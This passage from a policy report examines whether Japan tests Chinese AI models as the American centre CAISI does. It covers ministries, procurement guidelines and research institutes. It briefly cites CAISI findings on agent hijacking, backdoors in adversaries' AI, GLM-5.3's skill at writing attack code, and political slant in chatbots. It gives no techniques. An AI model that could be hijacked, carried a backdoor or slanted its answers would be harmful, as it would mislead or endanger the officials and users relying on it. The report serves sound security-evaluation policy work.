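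In the draft AI plan, the government promises a system for connecting evaluation results to rules, guidelines and the way ministries work. This suggests that no such system is working well yet. Until one is, ministries may learn of a finding that GLM-5.3 is good at writing attack code without changing what they do.

### Who else in Japan examines Chinese models?

Other Japanese bodies do related work, but none publicly assesses Chinese models as CAISI does. The cybersecurity office advises ministries on particular products but doesn't publish its advice. Under Project YATA-Shield, the government also plans to use powerful AI to search its own important systems for flaws. This would protect those systems against any attacker, including one using a Chinese model, but it wouldn't assess the model itself.

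Under the Cabinet Office's plan, the defense ministry is to be consulted and informed but has no testing role. It may well examine Chinese models in secret, since a military has reason to know what an opponent's AI can do, but secret findings wouldn't help a town hall choose a chatbot.

Much of Japan's technical knowledge is in public research institutes. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, built data for making Japanese-language models safer, and the AI Safety Institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The AI Safety Institute also paid NEC and other companies to develop its testing tool. The Cabinet Office complains that the AI Safety Institute uses the researchers' work without directing it. A joint project between them could quickly test Chinese models in Japanese, because the researchers already have much of the expertise and wouldn't have to wait for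 the AI Safety Institute to hire more people.

The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a foreign-policy think tank in Tokyo, took up the political side in *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era*, published on October 23, 2026. Its subtitle warns that the government's strategic communications may fail to reach generative AI. This problem is different from censorship in Chinese models. If a chatbot never takes in what the Japanese government publishes about the Senkaku islands, it may leave out Japan's position even though nobody trained it to, and an American chatbot could have the same gap.

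### Have CAISI's findings reached Japanese decisions?

There is little public sign that Japan's AI Safety Institute assesses Chinese models for national security. The Cabinet Office's April plan describes the new work of CAISI, the American center, on adversaries' AI, backdoors and the adoption of foreign systems. But the plan doesn't mention the results of CAISI's DeepSeek tests, which NIST had published six months earlier. The Japanese institute's annual report and the draft AI plan don't cite them either.

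CAISI seems to have influenced Japan more as an example than as a source of evidence. When the Cabinet Office argued in a paper that Japan's institute should grow, it described CAISI under a heading about foreign institutes' new emphasis on security and standards.

Timing explains part of this, because Japanese officials issued their warnings about DeepSeek in February 2025, almost eight months before CAISI's first results. The government could have used those results when it revised its procurement guideline in 2026, but the guideline still refers to the February notice. CAISI's figures on agent hijacking would have been particularly relevant because the government was about to give AI agents to officials.

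The findings on political slant are harder to apply in Japan. CAISI didn't ask its questions in Japanese, and Kimi K2 Thinking's scores varied so much between languages that they are a poor guide to what it would write in Japanese. The Japanese institute could run these tests in Japanese, since checking the safety of Japanese-language output is one of the main uses of its new budget.

Some test results may reach Japan privately. The United States and Japan have agreed to work together on developing industry standards, and the draft AI plan calls for exchanges with both CAISI and the British institute. The cybersecurity office could be using American findings in unpublished advice. But for its quick test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, CAISI worked with Britain's institute, which has far more experience than Japan's in testing hacking ability.

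In November 2026, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that the Japanese government would also ask American AI companies for early information about software flaws, after a surge in cyberattacks. That could help Japanese ministries fix their systems before an attacker using GLM-5.3 finds the same flaws, but they would depend on American companies for the warning.
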